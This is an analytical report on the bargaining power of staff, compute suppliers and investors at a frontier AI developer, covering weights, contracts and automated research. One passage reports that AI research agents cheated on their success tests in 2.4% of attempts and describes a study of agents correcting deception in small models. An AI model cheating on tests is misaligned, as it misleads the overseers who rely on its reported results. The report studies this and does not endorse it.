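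Employees who stay behind have much less bargaining power. Many at Windsurf initially expected to get little or nothing from Google's deal. When Cognition then bought Windsurf, it promised all the remaining employees a share of the proceeds and let their existing shares vest immediately.

Competition authorities have started to treat deals to hire a company's team and license its technology as something close to a merger. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had in effect acquired a business from Inflection, because the team brought its know-how and Microsoft had also licensed Inflection's technology. The authority cleared the deal because it did not expect serious harm to competition.

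Researchers who join a larger company through a deal with their start-up can leave that company too. Google's deal with Character.AI brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most modern language models. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later.

### One researcher, a team or most of the firm

Shazeer was one of six researchers who left Google DeepMind that month. Another was John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures and went to Anthropic. The six were unusually valuable, but they went to three different companies, and Google's management remained in charge. A researcher who might leave alone can usually bargain for more pay, more compute or a better project, but she can rarely change the board's mind about anything larger because the company can carry on without her.

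A team that leaves together can take a line of research with it. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 and built one of its strongest competitors. But OpenAI had enough other researchers to continue, and the departures did not force it to change its leaders or plans. If a company fears losing such a team, the team may get its way over its own project but have little influence over the rest of the business.

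A company's survival comes into question only when most of its important people might leave at once, as at OpenAI in 2023. Such a departure is harder to arrange at a larger company. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, almost seven times as many as OpenAI in November 2023, and few companies could employ them all or give them enough compute. But a rival might need only the few hundred people who know best how to train the models. Many of them probably joined early, so they are likely to have earned most of their original shares already, and the listing lets them sell.

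## What the company does own: weights, code, cash and automated research

A frontier AI developer whose research team leaves still has its model weights, the code and data that produced them, its customer contracts, its brand and its cash. If these assets could earn money for years without the researchers, the directors could ignore a threat to walk out.

Anthropic earned about $14 million of revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, according to a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress. Both figures were higher than at any other technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. But they could mean either that the staff are extremely productive or that the models earn money without much help from them. What matters is how quickly each asset would lose its value if the research team left and nobody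 replaced it. Here are some rough estimates:

| Asset | How long it would keep most of its value | What reduces its value |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Three to nine months | Cheaper and better rival models |
| Training code and data | Perhaps one or two years | New methods, new chips, expiring licences |
| Customers | Months; under two months of revenue is under contract | Freedom to leave |
| Brand | Years, unless it depends on people who left | Departures and outdated models |
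| Cash | About two and a half years without revenue | Payments already promised |

### Weights

Weights do not wear out. A copy of Claude would answer questions as well in ten years as it does today, but customers would pay much less for the answers.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 66% a quarter when a level of performance was new, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later.

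Suppose Anthropic's researchers left and its models stayed as they were. Kahn reported first-half revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of $2.4 billion for the tokens (pieces of text) served to customers, or about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of cost. If prices fell 47% a quarter and the company could not cut costs, revenue per dollar of cost would fall to about $1 after three quarters, leaving no profit. If prices fell 66% a quarter, this would take less than six months.

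The unchanged models would earn about 40% of what they would have earned over one year if prices had stayed level, and about 20% over two years. In the earlier example with a company, a research team and a compute owner, the company and the compute owner could make 20 out of 100 without the team. That figure looks reasonable for a long dispute, but too low for one that lasts a few weeks.

Real prices might fall more slowly, because businesses also pay for reliability and for software that fits their work. The 13-fold figure is also uncertain, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Still, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier.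 A company whose models stopped improving would therefore struggle to keep its advantage.

Tabarrok (2026) argued in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because the leaders keep making their own models cheaper to run. This is a good argument for a developer with a working research team, but one that had lost its team would get much less of this benefit.

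Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a medium-sized model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error instead.

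Developers usually forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model. But developers often cannot tell what customers do with the answers, let alone prove it in court. A model trained this way is generally weaker than the original, so distillation reduces the value of owning the weights but does not eliminate it.

Even if a developer has legal title to its weights, its suppliers can switch off the machines that run them. Some suppliers also hold licences to a developer's models.

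If a thief copied the weights, the company would still have them but could lose exclusive use of them. A court order could not reliably restore that exclusivity, because nobody can be sure of finding every copy of a leaked file. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against such theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

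### Code, data, customers and brand

Training code probably keeps its value longer than any one model, because the company can use it to train the next one. But engineers write it for particular chips and methods, and have to update it when those change. The advantage it gives over rivals also fades as they find cheaper methods. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggested that the computing needed to match a fixed level of capability may fall 60-fold a year. One commenter thought this was too high, but found a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in cost roughly reasonable.

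Data that the staff wrote stays with the company indefinitely, while licensed data stays only as long as the licence lasts. Old data may be of little use for teaching a new model what the previous one already does well.

Customers are free to leave, though they might not do so quickly. Anthropic's $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue was less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Kahn reported that the company has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments and no right to cancel. By June, some companies were already looking for cheaper models, according to Axios.

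The third quarter of 2026 is mild evidence that customers are patient. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's models had been weak for a while compared with its rivals', yet revenue grew by about 45% in three months. Demand for AI was rising quickly, though, and customers could expect Anthropic to release better models soon. They would have less reason to wait if its researchers had left.

The company owns the name Claude, but part of its reputation belongs to particular people. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors. If he left with the researchers, some customers might follow him, as Saatchi & Saatchi's clients followed its chairman.

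### Cash

Cash does not become obsolete. Zinner reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales after fees. About $12.5 billion of this replaced financing that Google and the chipmaker AMD had already promised, so the sales added less to Anthropic's total resources than to its cash.

With the $131 billion it held in October, Anthropic would have about $248 billion, ignoring what it has earned and spent since. That is more than three times what it has promised to pay in the year after September 2026, but a little over half of what is due before the end of 2030. If its revenue stopped, the cash would cover these payments for about two and a half years, or longer if Anthropic could cancel some of them or rent the machines to someone else.

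Without revenue, keeping the research team would not make the company's cash last much longer, because the team needs compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and this spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Of the company's assets, cash still helps it most in a dispute with its staff. The directors can use it to match a rival's offers or hire a new team. Anthropic has almost ten times as much cash as Microsoft expected in 2023 to pay for OpenAI's whole staff.

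However, a new team takes time to produce anything. Meta's hiring campaign took roughly ten months to yield a new model. By then, a company that had lost its researchers might no longer profit from its old models. It could probably survive on its cash, but it would have lost its place among the leading developers.

### When AI does the research

Researchers have less leverage over a company if it can continue its research without most of them. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and noted that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

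*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose experiments as well as human experts. It used eight open-ended problems from AI development, such as selecting training data. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code so that the model's coding skill wouldn't affect the result. Each attempt could use one advanced AI chip for up to 40 hours. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had the same budget and coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

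The study mainly measured how much chip time a researcher, human or AI, needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up.

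AI agents have also done well at some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study carried out partly at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception and a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, testing training methods and sharing their results.

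For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers received $150.

This comparison favoured the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas. But when Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea, the agents did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

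In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. So a company that lost its researchers could probably use the models it already owned to do some of the work of building its next model.

The company's records would also become more useful, because an AI agent can read the logs of every experiment that departed researchers ran. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's results, performance on one fault fell by about a quarter, though they ran this comparison only once.

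### The three-party example with automated research

An automated researcher is a set of weights running on chips. The company that owns the weights does not have to persuade the researcher to stay, but still needs the chips to run it.

In the earlier example, the team and the compute owner could make 80 of the full 100 by themselves, but the company and the compute owner could make only 20.

Suppose that automated research raises this 20 to 80. The company adds 80 if it joins second, right after the compute owner, 20 if it joins last, and nothing otherwise. Its average over the six possible orders is (80 + 20 + 20) / 6, or 20. The same calculation gives the team 20 and the compute owner 60.

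| What F and C can make without the team | Company (F) | Team (R) | Compute owner (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The team loses half its share because the others would now lose 20 instead of 80 if it left. The company and the compute owner each gain 10. The compute owner gains as much even though the company owns the automated researchers, because they are useless without compute. Automated researchers may also need more compute than human researchers do. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.0 chose experiments more efficiently when it did more reasoning, which itself uses compute.

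The company would benefit much more if many suppliers sold compute at cost. Without the team, it could then make 80 instead of 20 and keep all of the increase. The team could still make 80 elsewhere if the market had room for both businesses. If they competed for the same customers, both would probably make less.

If research were automated, a board in the position of OpenAI's in 2023 might be able to let most of its researchers leave. The staff would then lose their effective veto, and the rules about who elects the directors would matter more. This would help a board delay a dangerous model against its staff's wishes, but it would also help a board release one over their objections, because the staff could no longer stop the work by resigning.

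### Why a few researchers might become more powerful

Automation might instead give more power to the few people who decide which problems to work on and whether to believe the results, because their judgement would be the scarce part of research if everything else became cheap and fast.

Suppose the company employs 500 researchers, but ten of them could direct enough AI agents to do the whole team's work. If the company still makes only 20 without those ten, and they can make 80 with the compute owner, they get the 40 that previously went to all 500. Each of them would then get 50 times what the average researcher got before. Ten people can also agree to leave together much more easily than 500 can, because they would not need a public letter or a new employer willing to hire hundreds of their colleagues.

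The two studies give this view some support. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, so they did not test whether AI can find problems worth solving. They also found that models were worse than the best human experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. When they hid the scoring method for four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues gave their agents clear tests of success and caught them cheating in 2.4% of attempts. A company that relied on such agents would need someone to choose good tests and notice cheating.

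But the studies do not show that human researchers are more original than AI. Jaffe and Sherburn found no fundamentally new component in any of the 540 AI solutions they classified, or in the human experts' solutions. A company with $117 billion of new money could also offer ten people $1 billion each using less than 10% of it. They might refuse if they were already rich or wanted a say in the company's decisions.

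On the evidence so far, ordinary researchers will probably lose bargaining power first, because AI already does well once someone has chosen the problem and a way to measure success. The people who make those choices may gain power for a while, but neither study measures how quickly AI is learning to make them. In the example, the compute owner gets 60 if AI can replace the whole team and 50 if ten people remain essential.

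## Rented compute: contract terms and bargaining power

The compute owner in the three-party example can demand so much because nobody else has enough machines and no contract limits its price. But Anthropic rents from several companies, under contracts that set much of what it will pay for years. A supplier's power over Anthropic therefore depends on how soon the supplier can take its machines back and how long Anthropic would need to replace them.

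### What the contracts fix and what they leave open

A large compute contract normally sets how much capacity the supplier will provide, what it costs, when it must be ready, how long the deal lasts and how each side can exit. Anthropic has disclosed the total amounts and exit terms of its biggest contracts.

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, so it owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the machines. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays them the difference. The minimums below come from the 2 November filing, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The yearly averages are Sean's calculations.

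| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per year | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | The same, but Anthropic can also drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
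| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37.2 billion at full delivery | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The SpaceX rent is $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is more than the average minimums for the three cloud companies combined. Anthropic may spend well above those minimums, but the SpaceX contracts are still very large for agreements that either side can end in three months.

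Take-or-pay terms make it harder for either side to reopen the deal, because Google cannot threaten to evict Anthropic during a shortage and Anthropic cannot threaten to leave if compute prices fall. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) points out that wanting less compute would not entitle Anthropic to pay less. If the market price of compute halved, Anthropic could owe Google $16.5 billion a year for machines it could rent elsewhere for about $8 billion.

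Delivery is harder to settle in advance because a contract can set the consequences of a delay but can't guarantee that the builder will finish on time. For example, SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips to Google for $920 million a month. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google could cancel or take fewer chips if SpaceX had not delivered them all within a month after September 30.

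Anthropic bears a similar risk with its smaller suppliers, some of which have yet to borrow the money they need. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with Lambda ends if Lambda cannot lease a site (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*). Anthropic would owe nothing for machines that never arrived, but it would still lack the compute.

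A contract is also unlikely to cover everything that happens once the machines are running. Whoever runs the data centre decides which customer's faulty machines to repair first and who gets spare capacity in a busy week. A supplier that wanted to put pressure on Anthropic could delay its repairs and its access to spare capacity without clearly breaking the contract. Anthropic would struggle to prove a serious breach, so it would have to keep paying.

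### The SpaceX lease

In May 2026, SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. xAI had built the Memphis data centre to train its Grok models, but had since moved training to a newer site, Colossus 2. xAI had also struggled to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips (Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* quotes SpaceX as calling the deal a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". SpaceX had little better use for the machines at the time, so it was not in a strong position to threaten to take them back.

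Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total for the full three years, but reported that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then said that SpaceX had committed to only 180 days. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He promised Anthropic a reasonable "off-ramp" but said that SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very scarce. SpaceX's June prospectus described three fixed months followed by a right to give 90 days' notice, which adds up to about 180 days.

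Musk also said in May that SpaceX had the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The contracts probably don't include that right. SpaceX has not published them, but *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes terms from both companies' filings, and none of those terms grants it.

If the clause does exist, a court would find it very hard to decide whether an AI model had harmed humanity. SpaceX runs the data centre, so it might switch off the machines without waiting for a court. From early 2027 SpaceX can give 90 days' notice for any reason or none, so the clause would then matter only if it let SpaceX reclaim the machines sooner. In July Musk said that he would not sabotage Anthropic (Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026)), but Anthropic probably cannot enforce that promise.

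When SpaceX was preparing to list its shares, the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked why it had not filed its contracts with Anthropic. A company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends. Cape Fear Advisors quoted SpaceX's answer that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers, because frontier compute was scarce, or use it for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, since doing so kept the contracts private.

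By October the two companies had enlarged the deal to $3.1 billion a month and postponed the earliest date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Each gave up some freedom to leave in return for a few more months of certainty, but either could still be out by the middle of 2027.

In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on a podcast that SpaceX should use its exit right to raise the rent. If data centres became scarcer, he said, SpaceX could cancel the contract and offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. According to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, he expected newly elected Democratic governors to end tax breaks for data centres and slow their construction. Musk replied that the clause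 works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap, and that neither side would have reason to complain.

A few days later, word spread that Anthropic's executives had told financial analysts that the SpaceX deal would not run beyond the second quarter of 2027. *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久 马斯克秒回* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports this second-hand, along with Musk's reply that SpaceX would gladly take back all the machines but he expected the opposite to happen. Both companies benefit from appearing ready to leave, so these statements are weak evidence of what either will do.

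The rent Google agreed to pay is better evidence. It comes to about $8,400 a month per chip, compared with about $3,800 in Anthropic's original deal for about 325,000 chips. Google's chips may be newer, and the two prices don't cover exactly the same services. Still, a large customer agreed to pay SpaceX more than twice as much per chip only a month after Anthropic signed.

### How much more Anthropic would pay

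Doubling a rent of $3.1 billion a month would cost Anthropic an extra $37.2 billion a year. Tripling it would cost an extra $74.4 billion, more than the $68 billion Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace.

Whether Anthropic would agree depends on how long it would have to go without the machines, how much it would lose in the meantime and what it would cost to move. Suppose SpaceX gives notice and offers a new one-year contract at a higher rent. If Anthropic refuses, it has no replacement for g months after the old contract ends. It loses a value of V in each of those months, and then rents similar machines elsewhere at today's price. Suppose that moving costs $3 billion. In billions of dollars, refusing costs

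gV + 3.1 × (12 − g) + 3,

while accepting costs twelve times the new monthly rent. Anthropic should accept if that is cheaper. The table gives the smallest monthly loss, V, at which it should.

| Months without a replacement (g) | Monthly loss that justifies double rent | Monthly loss that justifies triple rent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $14.5 billion | $26.9 billion |
| 6 | $8.8 billion | $15.0 billion |
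| 9 | $6.9 billion | $11.0 billion |

In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $1.70 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. At that rate, machines that rent for $3.1 billion a month would bring in about $5.3 billion a month, less than the $6.2 billion they would cost if the rent doubled. Anthropic should therefore refuse to pay double, even if it would have to go nine months without replacements.

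Revenue is a poor measure of the loss, though. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If Anthropic lost the SpaceX machines, it could move some of its research machines to serving customers and keep much of its revenue for a while. But its next models would then arrive late, while its rivals kept improving theirs. Anthropic might value each lost month of research at several billion dollars, in which case paying double rent could be worthwhile.

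The length of the gap depends on how early Anthropic starts looking for replacement compute. Global Data Center Hub reported that the company arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before the machines become available. If it started looking only when it received 90 days' notice, it might go without replacements for nine months or more after the notice period ended. It might have no gap if it had already ordered them.

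Even if Anthropic would pay up to double its current rent, or $6.2 billion a month, SpaceX might not get that much. Suppose SpaceX needed two months to install a new tenant at the current rent. It would then collect $31 billion in the year after evicting Anthropic, or about $2.6 billion a month. If the two companies split the gains from a deal equally, as in the model of ownership, they would settle on about $4.4 billion a month, which is 42% more than the current rent, or about $15 billion more a year.

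If, however, another customer would pay $6.2 billion a month immediately, SpaceX would accept nothing less from Anthropic, and Anthropic would have to pay about as much to any other provider. Palihapitiya's forecast therefore depends mostly on whether compute rents double market-wide. Economists would not call such an increase hold-up, because SpaceX would not be exploiting Anthropic's cost of moving. A long contract would protect Anthropic from the increase, as its contracts with the three cloud companies probably do, but its SpaceX contracts will stop protecting it in 2027.

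### When the tenant has the upper hand

A compute provider with spare capacity and one large customer can't easily threaten to cut that customer off. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, more than the American government. That was about $5.0 billion, and Anthropic was not yet paying the full rent. SpaceX's AI business had just made its first profit.

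SpaceX will also have far more machines to rent out. It had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September and expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year, and Musk was confident of adding about 10 more in 2027 (凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026)). Colossus 1 uses about 0.3 gigawatts. If SpaceX builds even half of what Musk expects, it will need several large new tenants around the time Anthropic can leave, unless it uses the capacity for its own models.

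SpaceX's contracts with Google and the start-up Reflection AI contain exit clauses similar to the one in its contract with Anthropic. If SpaceX used its right to end the Anthropic contract to extract a much higher rent, those new tenants would notice, and other customers would probably demand longer fixed terms or lower prices. Klein, Crawford and Alchian thought this concern for future business prevented most hold-up.

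High rents should attract competitors too. Musk told an investment conference in November that SpaceX was earning $50 billion a year from a $35 billion investment. If renting out compute is nearly that profitable, other companies have a strong reason to build data centres, although they first need power, permits and loans.

SpaceX still has some good alternatives. Musk said in late November that Google wanted more of SpaceX's compute (Kowalski, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026), though he had an obvious interest in saying so while Anthropic was considering its options. He has also suggested that renting out chips may be more profitable than developing new AI with them (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026). If he believes this, SpaceX is more likely to take the machines back to rent them to a higher-paying tenant than to use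 them for Grok.

Anthropic's position may be weakest in the spring and summer of 2027. It plans to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, so Cape Fear Advisors expected it to drop the SpaceX deal first. But much of this capacity will arrive later. Of the $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on conditions or carry a right to terminate, Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion by the end of September 2027. SpaceX can give notice up to nine months before then. If lenders become more cautious about data centres, as Musk says they already have, some of the replacement capacity could arrive later still.

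### Moving between types of chip

A developer can easily copy its weights to another data centre, but getting a model to run well on a different maker's chips takes much longer. Each maker has its own programming tools, so engineers must rewrite the code that controls how a chip does arithmetic and moves data, then check that the model still gives the same answers. Mistakes can be hard to find. In 2025 Anthropic traced some of Claude's faulty answers to a flaw in the software that prepares models for Google's chips.

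Anthropic has already paid much of this cost, because its models run on chips from four makers. It also has software that assigns each job to a suitable machine. Forlini reported that the company called this software the product of "years of significant investment". In the numerical model of the lab and the chip supplier, such software raises λ, the share of the lab's work that keeps its value if the two stop working together, so it strengthens Anthropic's bargaining position even if Anthropic never moves a job.

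The software is of little use if the other suppliers have no machines free. Anthropic has often been unable to get as much compute as it wanted, so for much of 2026 the shortage, more than the differences between chips, was probably the main obstacle to leaving a supplier.

SpaceX rents out Nvidia chips, which more companies offer than any other kind. Moving from SpaceX to another Nvidia provider should require fairly little new code. Google's and Amazon's chips are harder to replace, because each company designs its own and supplies them in large numbers to few others. Anthropic's contracts partly match this difference, since it can be sure of Google's and Amazon's chips for seven to ten years but of SpaceX's for only a few months. In 1987, the economist Paul Joskow found a similar pattern in American coal contracts, with power plants signing longer contracts when they depended more heavily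 on one mine.

Microsoft is an exception, because its contract with Anthropic runs for more than six years even though it was for Nvidia chips when it was announced. Suppliers also want long contracts to borrow against, whichever chips they rent out. Musk could raise money based on SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, so he had less need for a long contract and could ask for a short lease.

### How OpenAI spread its suppliers

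OpenAI depended much more heavily on one supplier in 2023, when Microsoft was its only cloud provider. In January 2025, Microsoft let OpenAI buy compute elsewhere as long as Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025.

According to company announcements and press reports, by the end of 2025 OpenAI had deals worth about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with the data centre company CoreWeave. It had also agreed to buy chips from AMD and was designing its own with Broadcom. Oracle and Microsoft accounted for about 90% of the four cloud companies' total, so OpenAI still relied on them for most of what it had ordered.

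Splitting orders among suppliers helps a developer even when every machine is in use. Suppose all of a developer's compute is worth 100, and a share s of it would be worth 100√s because the developer would drop its least valuable work first. If one supplier owns all the compute, the developer would lose 100 without it, and splitting that amount equally gives the supplier 50. If five suppliers each own a fifth, losing any one leaves the developer with 100√0.8, or about 89. Each supplier can then demand about half of the 11 the developer would lose, and all five together get about 26.

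Suppliers would get better terms if the developer needed every one of them, or if they acted together, which competition law forbids. A training run that needs 100,000 chips in one place gains little from 20,000 chips in each of five cities. A developer may therefore depend on one or two suppliers for its largest training runs, while still being able to make suppliers compete to provide the machines that serve its customers.

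The SpaceX deal is less dangerous to Anthropic than its size suggests. Anthropic planned to use the Colossus 1 machines mainly to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive. That work is easy to divide among several sites. Losing the machines would still hurt Anthropic, but it would not necessarily interrupt a large training run.

### Whether developers are buying their own compute

The theory of ownership implies that a developer should own its machines if losing access to them would destroy much of the value of its work, and if it can raise the money. By that reasoning, Anthropic has little reason to buy Nvidia chips that it could rent from many companies, at least when compute is plentiful. It has more reason to seek control of specialised chips and the sites where it trains its largest models.

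Anthropic has mostly sought that control through long leases. Under its newer arrangement, Anthropic Direct, it has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent, before interest, over five-year leases. According to Global Data Center Hub, the company reserves the building before choosing the chips, and the first such site began operating in 2026. Anthropic, rather than a cloud company with its own AI models, decides which chips to install and how to use them. The partners who run the buildings have no rival AI models to run on the same machines.

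Five years also covers most of the time that an AI chip is worth using for the most demanding work. A company that controls a chip for those years gets nearly all the benefits of owning it, except the right to sell it. Owning the chip after that would be worth much less.

The drawback of long contracts is lost flexibility. Some of Anthropic's power and data centre contracts last 20 years, with payments that rise every year and no limit on the fuel costs that the supplier can pass on. Those contracts will outlast several generations of chips. If demand for Claude falls, Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX within months, but it has no such exit from a contract for a gas-fired power station built for it.

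This pattern broadly fits the theory, but other motives would produce it too. Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to be cheaper in the long run, and it has underestimated its compute needs before, so it would have good reason to reserve buildings early even if it fully trusted its suppliers. Oliver Williamson's account of hold-up would predict much the same pattern as the property-rights model, so the leases are not evidence for one over the other.

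Anthropic also could not have bought everything it uses. Its commitments of $900.9 billion are more than three times the cash it held after its listing. OpenAI has been in a similar position. Google and Meta could pay for their data centres from their large advertising profits. So the developers that own their compute are mainly those that were already rich, perhaps more because they could borrow or pay for it than because they most needed control.

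A developer that leases its own chips avoids the risk that a cloud company will want them back for a rival model, but it becomes dependent on whoever financed them. The financier normally has no say over the chips while the developer pays the rent, but can take them if the developer stops paying.

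## Suppliers that also hold shares, loans and licences

The company that finances a developer's chips often makes them too. Broadcom, for example, works with Google on Google's AI chips, leases those chips to Anthropic, has offered to lend Anthropic part of the rent and owns some Anthropic shares. A supplier like this can influence the developer as a shareholder, lender, licensee or reseller, though it usually has no seat on the developer's board.

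### Shares without votes

Anthropic's suppliers hold Class N shares, which earn the same profits as ordinary shares but carry no vote on general matters. Zinner put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% after the November listing. Neither company can use those shares to choose a director.

Owning shares changes the suppliers' incentives. If Amazon made Anthropic pay an extra dollar for compute, Amazon would lose about 15 cents through its stake, so it would still profit. But if a dispute cost Anthropic more than about seven times what Amazon gained, Amazon would lose money overall. A stake of this size therefore discourages very destructive threats, such as switching off machines during a training run, but not an ordinary price rise.

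Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but Zinner noted that each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon has presumably done so, since its stake is already above 12%. The caps therefore give Anthropic little protection. Amazon and Google may have wanted them for their own reasons, such as avoiding rules that apply to larger shareholdings.

When a cap prevents money from converting into shares, it remains an interest-free loan. Before the listing, Amazon had $6.2 billion of such loans to Anthropic. When they fell due, Amazon could recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. A lender that also owes the borrower money has an advantage over an ordinary lender because it can collect this way without suing.

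### When a financier should take control

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton used a 1992 model of an investor and a manager to conclude that which of them has control should sometimes depend on how well the business is doing.

Suppose a developer with no money of its own needs 80 from an investor, who will receive everything the business earns. The developer can follow its own plan, which includes research that it values at 40 for its mission, or it can drop the research and maximize sales. Good and bad times are equally likely. In good times, the developer's plan earns 100 and maximizing sales earns 110. In bad times, the plan earns 20 and maximizing sales earns 90.

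Including the value of the research, the plan is worth more than selling in good times (140 versus 110) but less in bad times (60 versus 90).

| Who decides | Good times | Bad times | Investor's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the developer | Own plan | Selling, after the investor pays for consent | 67.5 |
| Always the investor | Selling | Selling | 100 |
| Developer in good times, investor in bad | Own plan | Selling | 95 |

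If the developer always decides, the investor has to pay it 55 to change course in bad times: 40 for the lost research plus half of the gain of 30. The investor then gets back less than 80 on average and won't invest. If the investor always decides, the developer loses its research even in good times, because it cannot afford the 10 needed to compensate the investor. Under the third arrangement, the investor earns enough to invest, and whoever has control makes the better choice each time.

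An ordinary loan shifts control in much the same way when the borrower defaults. The trigger must be something a court can verify, such as a missed payment or a revenue figure.

### Google's and Amazon's conditions

Google's financing of Anthropic depends partly on revenue targets, but missing them has much milder consequences. According to Zinner, Google agreed in March 2026 to buy about $10 billion of shares and to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic asked for it by December 2030. Anthropic must satisfy conditions in some of its compute agreements with other parties and meet targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. If it misses the revenue targets, Google can postpone the money. Anthropic said it had exceeded them in the past.

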